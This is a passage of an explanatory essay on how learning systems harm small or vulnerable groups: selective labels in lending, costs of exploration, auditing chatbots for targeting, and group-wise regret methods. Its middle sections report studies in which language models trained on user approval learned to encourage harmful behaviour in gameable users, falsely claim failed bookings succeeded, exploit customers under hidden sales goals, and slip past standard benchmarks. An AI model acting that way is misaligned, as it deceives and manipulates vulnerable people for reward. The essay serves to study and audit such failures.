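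More data about the people a system accepts doesn't necessarily solve this. *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) simulated a bank that profits if at least 70% of its borrowers repay. The bank first lent only to people above a fixed credit score, then trained a model on their repayments. When the starting cut-off was 650 or more, on a scale from 300 to 820, the bank's lending decisions remained nearly useless however much data it collected. With these cut-offs, the bank still approved Black and white applicants at equal rates, so a check of approval rates alone would have missed the problem.

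Retraining doesn't reliably help either. Many standard algorithms change a rule only when it makes errors on the training data. If those data cover only the people the rule accepted, and it was right about all of them, the algorithm leaves the rule unchanged and everyone else is still rejected. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that such a system can't recover from a starting rule that was too strict.

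### Measuring fairness when outcomes are missing

Missing outcomes also distort fairness figures. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives an example using equality of opportunity, which requires a lender to approve creditworthy applicants at the same rate in each group. Suppose the lender approves 80% of them in one group and 10% in the other, a true gap of 70 percentage points. If the lender uses only the people it accepted, both approval rates are 100% by definition and the calculated gap is zero.

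The lender can fill in the missing outcomes with predictions, but the resulting estimates are least reliable for the group it rejects most. Valdrighi and colleagues show that the error in an average, such as a group's repayment rate, equals the group's rejection rate times the average prediction error among those rejected. If predictions for rejected applicants are 30 points too low, the group's estimated repayment rate is 27 points too low when the lender rejects 90% of the group, but only 6 points too low when it rejects 20%.

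The SELLF method adds two penalties to a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The first applies when the gap calculated with predicted outcomes exceeds half the permitted gap, leaving the other half to cover prediction errors. The second applies when the people the lender rejects differ too much from those it has accepted before. This encourages the lender to accept some people of the kinds it usually rejects, so that it can check its predictions. When training the predictor, SELLF gives more weight to accepted applicants who resemble people the lender rarely accepts.

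Valdrighi and colleagues tested SELLF in three simulations based partly on real data. In the lending simulation, a borrower's credit score rose by one point after repayment and fell by one after default. Each lender started with 1,000 units of money. The permitted gap was 0.05. The results are averages over ten runs.

| Lender | True gap in approval of creditworthy applicants | Average money held |
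|---|---|---|
| Maximizes profit only | 0.38 | 1,625 |
| Xu and colleagues' fairness method, using accepted applicants only | 0.30 | 1,630 |
| Fairness method that sees every true outcome | 0.05 | 1,157 |
| SELLF | 0.03 | 1,246 |
| SELLF, with outright rejection below a 25% chance of acceptance | 0.05 | 1,326 |

SELLF nearly closed the gap, but its average gain over its starting money was only 246 units, about 39% of the profit-maximizing lender's 625.

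The other two simulations were less clear-cut. In a bail simulation, SELLF reduced the gap in decision accuracy between Black and white defendants to 0.05, compared with 0.09 for the algorithm that only maximized reward. The version of SELLF with outright rejections reduced it to 0.02. An algorithm called FOCOPS earned the highest reward, ending every run with exactly the 1,000 units it started with. A policy that released nobody would get the same result, so FOCOPS may have earned the best score by releasing nobody, which would have produced no outcomes.

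In a simulation of school admissions, the aim was to equalize the groups' chances of passing an exam. The gap between groups was 0.12 with SELLF and 0.15 with the reward maximizer, and no method got it below 0.05.

These results support spending resources to get better information, but the simulations assume simple rules for how people respond to decisions. The method given every true outcome also isn't a reliable upper limit on performance, because its gap in the bail simulation was 0.08, compared with 0.06 for the same method without those outcomes.

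### Signs that learning has stopped

An operator can calculate each group's acceptance rate without knowing any missing outcomes. A rate near zero is a reason to investigate, particularly if it fell soon after launch, but it doesn't prove a mistake, because the option may really be bad for that group. The operator also needs the number of applicants from each group, since people who leave by choice don't appear as rejections.

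The operator should also record when the learner last tried the option on each group and how many trials it has made since its estimate for that group last changed much. On a dashboard, an estimate from three trials two years ago can look as current as one from yesterday.

A confidence interval can help show whether the learner rejected a treatment too early. After three failures in three trials, a 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 0% to about 71%. This range includes 50%, so the learner has stopped without good evidence that the new treatment is worse than an alternative that succeeds 50% of the time. If the new treatment had succeeded in 120 of 300 trials, the interval would be about 34% to 46%, which is below 50%, so stopping would be reasonable.

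The standard confidence interval can still mislead, because a learner tends to stop collecting data on a group just after results that were poor by chance. Komiyama and Noda use wider intervals that remain valid when earlier results determine which data the learner collects. An operator who uses standard intervals should treat a borderline case as unresolved.

Calculating the best and worst cases also helps with one-sided decisions. If a lender accepts 10% of a group and 80% of those people repay, the whole group's repayment rate could be anywhere from 8% to 98%. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) studies what an evaluator can infer about an algorithm's accuracy and fairness from such incomplete records.

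### Continued trials and who pays for them

The direct remedy is to keep trying the option occasionally on groups the learner has dropped. Kilbertus and colleagues show that a lender can learn the best policy if every kind of applicant has some chance of acceptance. The lender can also do this without randomness, for example by accepting every $n$th applicant. When the lender evaluates a policy, it has to weight each accepted person by the inverse of their chance of acceptance, so someone with a 2% chance counts as 50 people. Very small chances make the estimate unstable, because a few people then have a large effect on it.

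Suppose the learner in the treatment example gives the new treatment to one in 50 visitors from each dropped group. A group that began with three failures needs 15 more trials on average for its record to return to 50%, which takes about 750 visits. A group that began with one success in three trials needs about 250 visits. The trials would give either group another chance at the treatment, though it might lose the treatment again.

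These trials lose far fewer successes than the mistake they can correct. If the new treatment succeeds 40% of the time, the trials lose 2 successes per 1,000 visits. If it succeeds 60% of the time, wrongly excluding the group loses 100. However, a fixed trial rate makes regret grow linearly when the new treatment is worse, so the operator should reduce the rate as evidence accumulates, but not stop the trials while it is still uncertain which treatment is better.

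Exploration is harder to justify when one failure can do serious harm. Kilbertus and colleagues reject full randomization in bail decisions, which would mean releasing defendants by a coin flip, and say that even limited randomness in criminal justice needs a wider ethical debate. A failed loan can also damage the borrower's creditworthiness, as Wei notes, so a lender that counts only its own losses will underestimate the harm from a trial loan.

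In a hiring market, later firms can free ride on the one that takes the risk. In a short version of their paper, Komiyama and Noda argue for a public subsidy because information about the minority is a public good that firms acting alone won't provide enough of. An interview quota needs no subsidy, but part of the burden falls on skilled majority candidates who lose interviews. A single lender or clinic that expects to serve a group for years gets much of the benefit of its own trials, so it has a stronger reason to pay for them itself. The lender can cover the losses on its trial loans, and the clinic can compensate patients who volunteer for a treatment that currently looks worse.

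## Detecting a policy that treats a vulnerable few differently

The learners in the last section harmed groups because they had too little information about them, but having a lot of information about people can also lead a learner to harm them. Some people approve of treatment that is bad for them, and a learner that can recognize these people earns more reward by giving them that treatment while serving everyone else properly.

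### When harm lowers regret

Suppose people ask a chatbot about risky plans, and the reward is 1 for a thumbs-up and 0 otherwise. Most users (98%) give a thumbs-up to an honest warning 60% of the time and to encouragement 40% of the time. The other 2% are looking for permission, and give a thumbs-up to a warning 30% of the time and to encouragement 90% of the time. Encouragement is bad advice for all of them. The benchmark policy gives each user the reply they are more likely to approve of.

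| Policy | Average approval | Regret per million conversations | Conversations with bad advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn everyone | 59.4% | 12,000 | 0 |
| Encourage everyone | 41.0% | 196,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Encourage only the 2% | 60.6% | 0 | 20,000 |

Each piece of bad advice to the 2% lowers regret by 0.6. A chatbot that starts by warning everyone and gradually learns to target the 2% therefore has falling regret and rising approval. Long-run average utility also misses the harm, because targeting the 2% gives the highest possible average. Splitting regret by group doesn't reveal it either, because the 2% have a regret of 12,000 when the chatbot warns them and zero when it encourages them.

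Regret leaves out this harm however large the group is, as it did when islanders missed the storm warning. Context about where readers lived helped the news site serve islanders better, but here the same kind of context lets bad advice earn a higher reward.

The chatbot doesn't have to be sure whom it is talking to. If the chance that a user wants permission is $q$, encouragement gains $0.6q$ and loses $0.2(1-q)$ on average, so the net gain is positive whenever $q$ is above 25%. At that threshold, three in four of the users who get the bad advice don't want permission.

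### Training a chatbot on simulated approval

Researchers had already seen learning systems increase their reward by influencing people. In a simulation from *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023), a system that recommended political content learned to polarize users early on because this made its later recommendations succeed more often.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, first posted in November 2024, Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested whether a language model would single out the users who reward harm. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies from 1 to 10. Each round of training used the top-rated sixteenth of conversations as examples to imitate and the lowest-rated sixteenth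 as examples to avoid.

They used four settings. At first, every simulated user gave feedback that a model could exploit.

| Setting | What the user brought | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | A problem such as drinking, gambling or theft | Encourage the harmful behaviour |
| Booking | A request that failed because of an error the user couldn't see | Claim that the booking had worked, or talk the user out of it |
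| Advice | A question about trying something harmful for the first time | Leave out the risks and nudge the user towards it |
| Politics | A question on a political topic | Agree strongly, however extreme the user's view |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem was thinking of taking medication from work to sell. The trained model called this "a temporary loan" and advised her to keep a close eye on the inventory.

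Williams and colleagues then divided the therapy users into two types. "Gameable" users approved of encouragement, and the background notes that the model saw described them as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The notes described the other users, who gave more sensible feedback, as independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It also gave different advice to two users whose notes differed only in their character traits.

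The training method partly explains how so few users could have this effect. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) describes each round as 160 conversations, with the best ten and the worst ten used for training. If 2% of users are gameable, about three of the 160 conversations involve one. If all three get very high ratings, they make up 30% of the ten examples to imitate.

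The word "gullible" makes vulnerable users easy to identify, so Williams and colleagues also tested less obvious cues, with half of the users gameable. In one version, gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned to target gameable users even faster than before. In another, both types opened with the same message, so the model could tell them apart only from how the conversation continued. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with the others. Removing sensitive details from a user's profile therefore may not prevent targeting.

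Williams and colleagues also ran standard tests for toxicity and for sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear. When 2% of the therapy users were gameable, the trained model's scores matched its scores from before this training, probably because the test questions didn't contain the cues that set off the harmful behaviour. The mitigations they tried were only partly effective.

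This experiment shows that targeting can emerge, but not how often it does. The users were simulated, and the largest model tested had 27 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Williams and colleagues also wrote the rules for the feedback. For example, the booking tool consistently failed, and people who took up a harmful habit in the advice setting had a good experience and gave better ratings afterwards. They acknowledge that this is unrealistic, but argue that the 2% result needs only a small minority of real users to give feedback of this kind.

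### What later experiments changed

Eshuijs and colleagues trained 11 models, with up to 14 billion parameters, on versions of the therapy, advice and politics settings. Half of the users were gameable. A separate language model scored how harmful each reply was. The main measure was the average score for gameable users minus the average for the others.

Larger models had smaller gaps in the therapy setting but larger gaps in the other two. Further tests suggested that larger models respond better to explicit cues to be careful, such as being told that they are a therapist, but are also better at detecting subtle hints that a user wants validation. So a model that passes a test in one role could still fail in another.

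Most of the seven safety benchmarks examined didn't predict which models would develop a large gap. A sycophancy benchmark predicted it well in the advice setting but not in therapy. The models' behaviour before training wasn't a reliable guide either. Three models from the same family started with no gap in therapy and ended up with very different gaps, so an auditor has to test the model again after training.

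Measuring the gap between groups can also miss harm that reaches everyone. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, trained a chatbot on the emotional reactions of simulated users, some of whom privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They varied the share of these users from 0% to 50%, then tested the chatbot on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and the community decides whether they were at fault.

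Before training, the chatbot told 34% of the at-fault posters that they weren't in the wrong. Training raised this rate by three to four percentage points for every ten-point increase in the share of validation-seekers, and didn't raise it when there were none. During training, the chatbot couldn't see what each user wanted, so it became more lenient with everybody. Asking to be told if they were wrong gave at-fault posters no measurable protection. Averaged over six training runs, the rate rose by 11 points for those who asked and by 13 points for those who made no request.

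When Zhang and colleagues instead stated each user's goal during training, the chatbot mostly targeted users who wanted validation. It sided with them at least 96% of the time, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter with other posters who were at fault. The same reward can produce either targeting or a general decline in honesty, depending on what the learner can observe. Standard sycophancy and empathy benchmarks also failed to detect the general decline.

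### Evidence from real users

These experiments assume that some people approve of replies that are bad for them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this by using a language model to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025. About 0.076% had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for example because Claude confirmed a delusion. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable.

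In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential to distort people's beliefs, values or actions got a higher proportion of thumbs-ups than average. Approval was also above average where users appeared to have adopted false beliefs, but below average where they had acted against their own values, and these users often expressed regret. People may therefore give good ratings to harmful conversations when they don't notice the harm.

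This supports the assumption about approval, but it isn't evidence that Claude targets anyone. Sharma and colleagues couldn't see how the same users would have rated a different reply. Conversations with more vulnerable users had more potential for harm, but vulnerable people may ask different questions.

In the Meta study *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained the company's chatbot partly on real users' reactions. Users can attach a heart emoji to a reply, but only about 0.1% of replies get one. The researchers trained one model to predict these "Love" reactions, then used its predictions as part of the chatbot's reward, alongside scores for helpfulness and safety.

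In a live test that randomly assigned users to different versions, the version with the most weight on Love reactions got 28% more of them, or about 28 extra per 100,000 replies. Its helpfulness score fell by about 16% in offline tests, and its safety score fell too. "Bye" appeared in 2.8% of its replies, up from 0.7%, because people often leave a Love reaction at the end of a conversation. Love reactions increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Han and colleagues didn't measure how users fared or whether vulnerable users got different replies.

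*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a later account of chatbot training at Meta, concludes that models that predict user reactions aren't suitable as direct training targets. One reason it gives is that users tend to give thumbs-ups at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common. The developers still used these models to help rank candidate replies.

### What the tests showed before the GPT-4o update

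In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after the rollout was complete. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that the user feedback probably made the problem worse.

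Before launch, offline evaluations, including those that tested behaviour, "generally looked good", and the small number of users who tried the new version in live comparisons seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no sycophancy test among its launch checks and released the new version because of the positive results.

The live comparisons used thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Since the update also trained the model on thumbs ratings, the comparisons partly tested whether the training had achieved its goal, and they provided little independent evidence about whether the advice was good for people. OpenAI reported no comparison between vulnerable users and others, so the episode shows that approval can hide a harmful change, but not that GPT-4o targeted anyone.

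Later figures indicate how small the affected group can be. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports that hundreds of thousands of ChatGPT users are believed to be at risk each week. Sharma and colleagues put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 800 million, so the group at risk is around 0.1% of users or less.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes work with more than 170 mental health experts that reduced the number of responses falling short of its standards by 65–80%. According to The Decoder, the share of responses to psychosis-related prompts that followed OpenAI's rules rose from 27% to 92%. If those prompts came from 0.1% of users and nothing else changed, the average over all users would rise by only 0.065 percentage points. A fall of the same size would be just as hard to detect in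 that average.

These figures don't show that training on approval caused the earlier failures. They come from test prompts, and OpenAI warns that error rates on a related set of deliberately difficult tests don't represent ordinary use.

User preferences can also miss changes meant to help. OpenAI later tested "safety summaries", which are intended to let ChatGPT recognize risks that become clear only over time. In everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between responses with and without them. A company that kept only changes users preferred would have had no reason to keep the summaries.

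### Testing matched cases

To check for targeting, an auditor can write pairs of messages that differ only in the user's vulnerability. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, used such pairs to test 15 language models acting as customer service assistants. In one pair, the customer says either "Money is extremely tight for me right now" or "Money is not an issue for me right now."

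The harmful goal in this study came from the company's hidden instructions, not from training. In one example, an airline customer short of money had to choose between a $420 refund and a $150 voucher. Without a sales goal, the assistant recommended the refund in all 20 trials. When told to promote the voucher, the assistant gave the customer's tight finances as a reason to take the voucher.

Jiang and colleagues compared how much the hidden goal increased this kind of exploitation on each side of the pair. An auditor can use the same calculation for the effect of training:

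$$\tau = (h_{\text{after}}^{V} - h_{\text{before}}^{V}) - (h_{\text{after}}^{C} - h_{\text{before}}^{C}).$$

Here $h$ is the rate of harmful replies, $V$ marks the vulnerable version of each message and $C$ the matched control. Subtracting the rates measured before training removes any difference that already existed. In the study by Jiang and colleagues, averaged over nine models, a hidden sales goal raised exploitation by 10.4 percentage points more for customers short of money than for their controls, and by 6.7 points more for customers in distress. Customers who said they knew little about the subject were exploited slightly less than their controls.

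The auditor should report the two increases separately as well as $\tau$. The following made-up results show why.

| Effect of training | Harmful replies to vulnerable users | Harmful replies to matched controls | $\tau$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeting | 5% → 40% | 5% → 5% | 35 points |
| Lower standards for everyone | 5% → 20% | 5% → 20% | 0 |

Matched cases also solve the problem of small numbers. Suppose that 2% of users are vulnerable and that training raises their rate of harmful replies from 5% to 15%. A random sample of 1,000 conversations would include about 20 of these users, and the expected number of harmful replies to them would rise from one to three, which could easily be chance. With 500 matched pairs, the expected number would rise from 25 to 75.

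It is hard to know what to vary, because the experiment with favourite colours suggests that a learner may respond to a cue that no auditor would think of. Williams and colleagues argue that the developer needs to check replies to the kinds of messages used in training, because other messages may not contain the cue. The auditor can start from real conversations and change one detail at a time, including the chatbot's stored notes about the user. Some tests should run for several turns, since the model may identify vulnerable users only from their later replies. If nobody can list the relevant vulnerabilities, the auditor could try to estimate how many people the policy makes worse off.

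The auditor has to score whether each reply is good for the person who gets it, because a different reply isn't necessarily a worse one. Someone in a crisis, for example, may need more caution and a referral to a doctor. The scorers shouldn't see the user's rating. For the airline customer, the score could be the money lost. For medical or personal advice, scoring may require experts or a follow-up with the user. Language models can help with obvious cases, but the ones Williams and colleagues used often missed the subtler nudging in the booking and advice settings.

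*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) uses experiments with people in the US, the UK and India to measure whether participants' beliefs and decisions change, as well as whether the model uses manipulative tactics.

The auditor should still record approval, because targeting would raise approval while lowering welfare. In an experiment by Jiang and colleagues, people took advice from a version of GPT-4o with a hidden objective. Their odds of choosing the worse option rose five- to eightfold, but they still rated the adviser as helpful.

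## Choosing the groups and measuring each one's regret

When the reward tracks how people fare, calculating regret for each group can reveal losses that the total hides. It could not reveal the chatbot's harm to its vulnerable users, because the chatbot's reward counted that harm as success. Before calculating group regret, the auditor has to decide which groups to examine, what to compare each one with, and whether to report its total loss or its loss per visit. These choices can change which group looks worst off.

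### Groups that overlap

Suppose the news site checks two groups, islanders and pensioners. Pensioners make a tenth of island visits, and they click on the weather 13% of the time and the lead story 28%. Other islanders click on the weather 43% of the time and the lead story 8%, so the averages for all islanders are still 40% and 10%. The site shows every islander the weather and everyone else the lead story, which mainland pensioners prefer.

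| Group | Share of visits | Best single headline for the group | Loss per visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Islanders | 2% | Weather | 0 |
| Pensioners | 20% | Lead story | 0.0015 |
| Island pensioners | 0.2% | Lead story | 0.15 |

An auditor who checked only the first two groups would find almost nothing wrong. *Fair Recommender Systems for Intersecting Groups* (Ling and Ziani, 2026) therefore defines a separate regret for each intersection, meaning the people who share exactly the same group memberships.

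Group regret can also be negative. If the site switched island pensioners to the lead story, islanders as a whole would click on 41.5% of visits, more than the 40% they get from the best single headline. Some members of a group can still lose out when the group's regret is negative.

### Choosing a benchmark

Each group's benchmark is usually the rule its members would choose for themselves. Cousins (2022), in *Uncertainty and the Social Planner's Problem*, warns that this can favour a group that is already doing well. Suppose there are only two rules. The first gives group X a reward of 0.95 and group Y 0.40, and the second gives X 0.80 and Y 0.50. Y's regret under the first rule is 0.10, and X's regret under the second is 0.15. Minimizing worst-group regret, the largest regret of any group, would therefore mean choosing the first rule, although Y is worse off than X under both. The auditor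 should report each group's reward beside its regret.

The benchmark can also be unrealistically good for a small group if the auditor fits it to the same people it is tested on. *Oracle Efficient Algorithms for Groupwise Regret* (Acharya, Arunachaleswaran and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment on predicting medical costs in which one group had only 20 people. The best linear model in hindsight for that group had an average squared error of 0.0015, compared with 0.009 for the best model for everyone. With so few people, a model with 11 or more coefficients can fit much of their random variation, which no learner could have predicted. The auditor can avoid this by fitting the benchmark on half of a group's records and testing it on the other half.

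### Total regret or regret per visit

Acharya and colleagues also predicted incomes from US census data. The table shows an ordinary learner's regret on each group, measured in squared error against the best linear model for that group.

| Group, as labelled in the data | People | Total regret | Regret per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 42,441 | 14.67 | 0.35 |
| Black | 4,694 | 6.16 | 1.31 |
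| Asian-Pac-Islander | 1,519 | 5.82 | 3.83 |
| Amer-Indian-Eskimo | 471 | 3.55 | 7.54 |
| Other | 406 | 3.28 | 8.08 |

The two measures rank the groups in opposite orders. An auditor looking for harm to a small group needs the regret per visit and the number of people it was calculated from.

### Why a separate learner for each group isn't enough

If no one belongs to two groups, the simplest remedy is to run a separate learner for each group, which caps a group's regret at about $\sqrt{Kn}$ for $K$ actions and $n$ visits. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, a group's regret can't exceed $n$ anyway, so this cap is informative only when $n$ exceeds $K$. For 100 headlines and 50 visits, the cap is about 71, but regret can't exceed 50.

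Exact constants make matters worse. For a service that recommends one item per visit, Ling and Ziani prove a cap of

$$4\sqrt{2Kn\ln(2T)} + 2K,$$

where $T$ is the total number of visits from everyone and $n$ is the number expected from the group. With a million visits and 15 items, this cap stays above the largest possible loss until the group has made about 7,000 visits. Ling and Ziani also prove that no algorithm can guarantee a regret below the order of $\sqrt{n}$, but the constant is so small that the minimum for 1,000 visits is only 0.7. For a group of that size, the theorems allow almost anything from a negligible loss to a total one.

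When groups overlap, separate learners may recommend different actions for the same person, who can receive only one. Running a learner for each intersection solves this but divides the data very finely. Ten yes-or-no attributes produce 1,024 intersections, and twenty produce more than a million.

Pooling data across intersections can help or hurt. Ling and Ziani compared a separate learner for each intersection with two methods that pool data by group. In a simulation based on eight Goodreads book clubs, one pooling method had the lowest regret throughout, but they had set the tastes of people in several clubs to the average of those clubs' tastes, which favours pooling. In a simulation based on board game ratings, where people in an intersection could have quite different tastes from the rest of their groups, separate learners generally did as well or better. Neither pooling method has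 a general guarantee, and in one constructed example pooling leaves a group with regret that grows linearly.

### How sleeping experts work

Blum and Lykouris handle overlapping groups with "sleeping experts", a technique from the 1990s. Researchers still use it for this problem, as in *A general condition for fast rates in multi-group learning* (2026). Suppose a hospital predicts which patients will return within a month and later learns whether each prediction was right. It has a list of candidate rules and wants to predict well for women, people over 80, and several other groups.

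1. The hospital makes a copy of every rule for each group. Each copy is an expert that is awake only when a member of its group arrives. Another set of copies is awake for everyone.
2. When a patient arrives, the learner picks one of the awake experts at random, with probabilities proportional to their weights, and uses its prediction.
3. Once the outcome is known, the learner works out how much better or worse each awake expert did than the learner's own expected result. It adds this difference to the expert's running score $R$, and adds the size of the difference, ignoring its sign, to a second total $C$.
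4. The learner recalculates the weights of the awake experts. Sleeping experts keep their old weights.

An 85-year-old woman wakes the experts for both women and people over 80, so her result updates both sets.

Blum and Lykouris recommend an algorithm called AdaNormalHedge, which sets each weight to

$$w(R,C) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\Phi(R+1,C+1) - \Phi(R-1,C+1)\big], \qquad \Phi(R,C) = \exp\!\left(\frac{\max(0,R)^2}{3C}\right).$$

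With $C = 30$, an expert that has beaten the learner by a total of 10 has weight 0.64, and one that has only matched the learner has weight 0.005. If these two were the only experts awake, the learner would follow the better one about 99% of the time. An expert that has done worse than the learner by 1 or more has weight zero.

The resulting regret for a group with $n$ visits is at most of order $\sqrt{n\log N}$, where $N$ is the number of experts. If each of 20 groups has ten rules of its own and another ten rules apply to everyone, $N$ is 210. With the constant set to 1, regret for a group with 1,000 visits is at most about 73, or 0.073 per visit. Doubling the number of groups raises this limit only to about 78. The guarantee doesn't require patients to arrive in random order, and a group that finds a better rule later can add it.

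But the guarantee covers only the groups on the list. In another example from Blum and Lykouris, the listed groups are the whole population and one half of it. The learner has two rules. The first is always right for the unlisted half and always wrong for the listed half, and the second has a loss of 0.2 on everybody. AdaNormalHedge gives the first rule little weight because of its poor overall record, so people in the unlisted half lose at least 0.1 more per visit than they would under that rule. Neither listed group has positive regret in the long run. Adding the unlisted half to the list would fix this.

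The method also requires knowing how every awake expert would have done. With one-sided feedback, as in lending, Blum and Lykouris prove only weaker guarantees. For a group that makes 1,000 of a million visits, the guarantee described earlier caps regret at about 320, ignoring constants and a logarithmic factor. With ten groups, two alternative guarantees give caps of about 1,000 and 1,800, so neither is clearly below the largest possible loss of 1,000.

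### A measure that overlapping groups can't share

The guarantee works because a mistake about someone counts equally in every group they belong to. Some common measures lack this property, such as the average of a group's false-positive and false-negative rates. Blum and Lykouris prove that if each group is judged by this average, it may be impossible to serve two overlapping groups well.

Admissions to an honours class can illustrate their example. The maths club and the drama club are the same size, and a fifth of each club's members belong to both. Every student in only the maths club would pass, every student in only the drama club would fail, and half of the students in both would pass, but nobody can predict which half.

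The maths club does best if the school rejects the students in both clubs. The school then admits no maths club member who would fail and wrongly rejects a ninth of those who would pass, so the average of the two error rates is 5.6%. The drama club does best if the school admits these students, and its average is then also 5.6%. But the school can make only one decision about each student. Whatever mixture of admissions and rejections it chooses, the clubs' averages add up to 55.6%, so at least one club has an average of 27.8% or more, which is at least five times its best.

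The clubs' interests conflict because the students in both clubs are the only maths club members who would fail, so wrongly admitting them counts heavily against the maths club's score. The same mistake barely affects the drama club's score. If the school counted the proportion of wrong decisions instead, each club would have 10% errors either way and there would be no conflict.

### One learner per group

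The sleeping-experts approach needs a separate expert for every combination of a group and a rule, so it becomes impractical when there are many candidate rules, or infinitely many, as with linear models. Acharya and colleagues instead give each group one ordinary learner, trained only on that group's members. AdaNormalHedge then chooses among the learners for the current person's groups. Each group's regret is at most its learner's regret plus a term of order $\sqrt{n\log G}$, where $G$ is the number of groups.

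The experiment used 100,000 simulated people, each with one of three shapes and one of two colours. An ordinary learner had an overall regret of only 0.76, but its regret on every group was between 10 and 15. Overall regret was measured against a single linear model for everyone, which had a total error of 89.2. Three separate models, one for each shape, would have had a total error of 47.1. The ordinary learner was given everyone's groups, but it could use them only to shift its predictions up or down by a fixed amount.

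With the new method, regret was below 1 for each shape and negative for both colours. In the medical cost data, regret for smokers fell from 5.06 to 1.47. But the smallest groups in the census data gained almost nothing. Regret for "Other" fell from 3.28 to 3.21, well within the variation between runs, while regret for white people fell from 14.67 to −17.42. A method that guarantees low regret for every group can still do little for the smallest ones, because they have too little data.

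*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) uses a related method for language models, where a user reveals only which of two responses they prefer. One experiment simulated pairwise choices from 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees and checked six overlapping groups. For the worst-served group, the best fixed mix of coffees gave 28% more welfare than a standard method that ignores groups, but only 8% more than the paper's method.

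Serving the coffees at random left the worst-served group with a shortfall of 12%, smaller than under the standard method. Compared with random serving, the methods that ignored groups raised average welfare but lowered it for several groups. The theorem gives no protection at this sample size, because its cap on how strongly a group's members could prefer another mix is about 1.24 for a group with half of the respondents, and the scale ends at 1.

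### When there are too many groups to list

Acharya and colleagues' method has to go through every group, which is impossible if the auditor wants to protect all combinations of twenty or more attributes. In *Group-wise oracle-efficient algorithms for online multi-group learning* (2024), Deng, Hsu and Liu instead use an optimization procedure to search for the combination of group and rule on which the learner is doing worst. No efficient method can work for every possible sequence of arrivals, so they assume that arrivals are partly random or satisfy certain other conditions.

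Their main guarantee is weak for small groups because it caps every group's regret at about $\sqrt{dT/\sigma}$, where $d$ measures the complexity of the groups and rules, $T$ is the total number of visits, and $\sigma$ is 1 for fully random arrivals. With $d = 10$, $\sigma = 1$ and a million visits, the cap is about 3,200 before logarithmic factors, so it doesn't protect a group with 3,000 visits. A second version depends on the group's own number of visits but needs stronger assumptions. *Sample-Optimal Multi-Group Learning with an ERM Oracle* (2026) proves a bound for independent arrivals that also depends on the total number of visits.

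*Intersectional Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Constraint Spaces* (Eaton, Hussing and colleagues, 2025) considers problems in which actions affect what happens next. It sets a minimum reward for every group instead of limiting each group's regret. The algorithm repeatedly finds the group furthest below the minimum, then retrains the policy with extra reward for serving that group. In two of the three settings studied, the running time grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups.

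In a small test, a policy moved around a network and collected rewards of 0.1 to 0.3 per step. With no minimum reward for any group, the best policy went to a high-reward location and stayed there. When a minimum of 0.04 per step was set for each of three groups, all three reached it within a few rounds of training.

The reward here is a group's total, so a policy can raise it by visiting the group more often. A clinic can't do this because it doesn't choose how often its patients fall ill. If a group makes 0.1% of visits and gets the highest possible reward of 1 each time, its total divided by all visits is only 0.001, which can't meet a minimum of 0.04. Such a service needs a minimum on the average reward over the group's own visits.

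A group's size also matters when the learner has to choose one policy for everybody. *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* proves a regret bound with a term inversely proportional to the smallest group's share. The learner needs results from both groups to compare them, and a group with share $p$ supplies about $pn$ of any classifier's first $n$ results. Reducing the smaller group's share from 50% to 0.1% makes the term in the bound 500 times larger. A second bound, which holds however close the classifiers are in quality, grows by a factor of about 22. The regret in this study combines accuracy with the gap between groups' rates of positive predictions, so it doesn't show how much either group loses.

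### How many people it takes to detect a loss

Suppose an auditor randomly assigns users to the learner or to an alternative policy and compares a group's average rewards under the two. If the reward has standard deviation $s$ and the true loss is $D$, the number of group members needed under each policy is about

$$n = \frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2 s^2}{D^2}.$$

This gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the loss (its power) and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no loss. With $D = 0.05$ and $s = 0.5$, the largest possible standard deviation for a click, $n$ is about 1,600. An auditor who samples users at random needs about 1.6 million under each policy to get that many from a group that makes up 0.1% of users.

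| Group's share | Users per policy to detect a loss of 0.05 | Users per policy to detect a loss of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,600 | 39,000 |
| 10% | 16,000 | 390,000 |
| 1% | 160,000 | 3.9 million |
| 0.1% | 1.6 million | 39 million |

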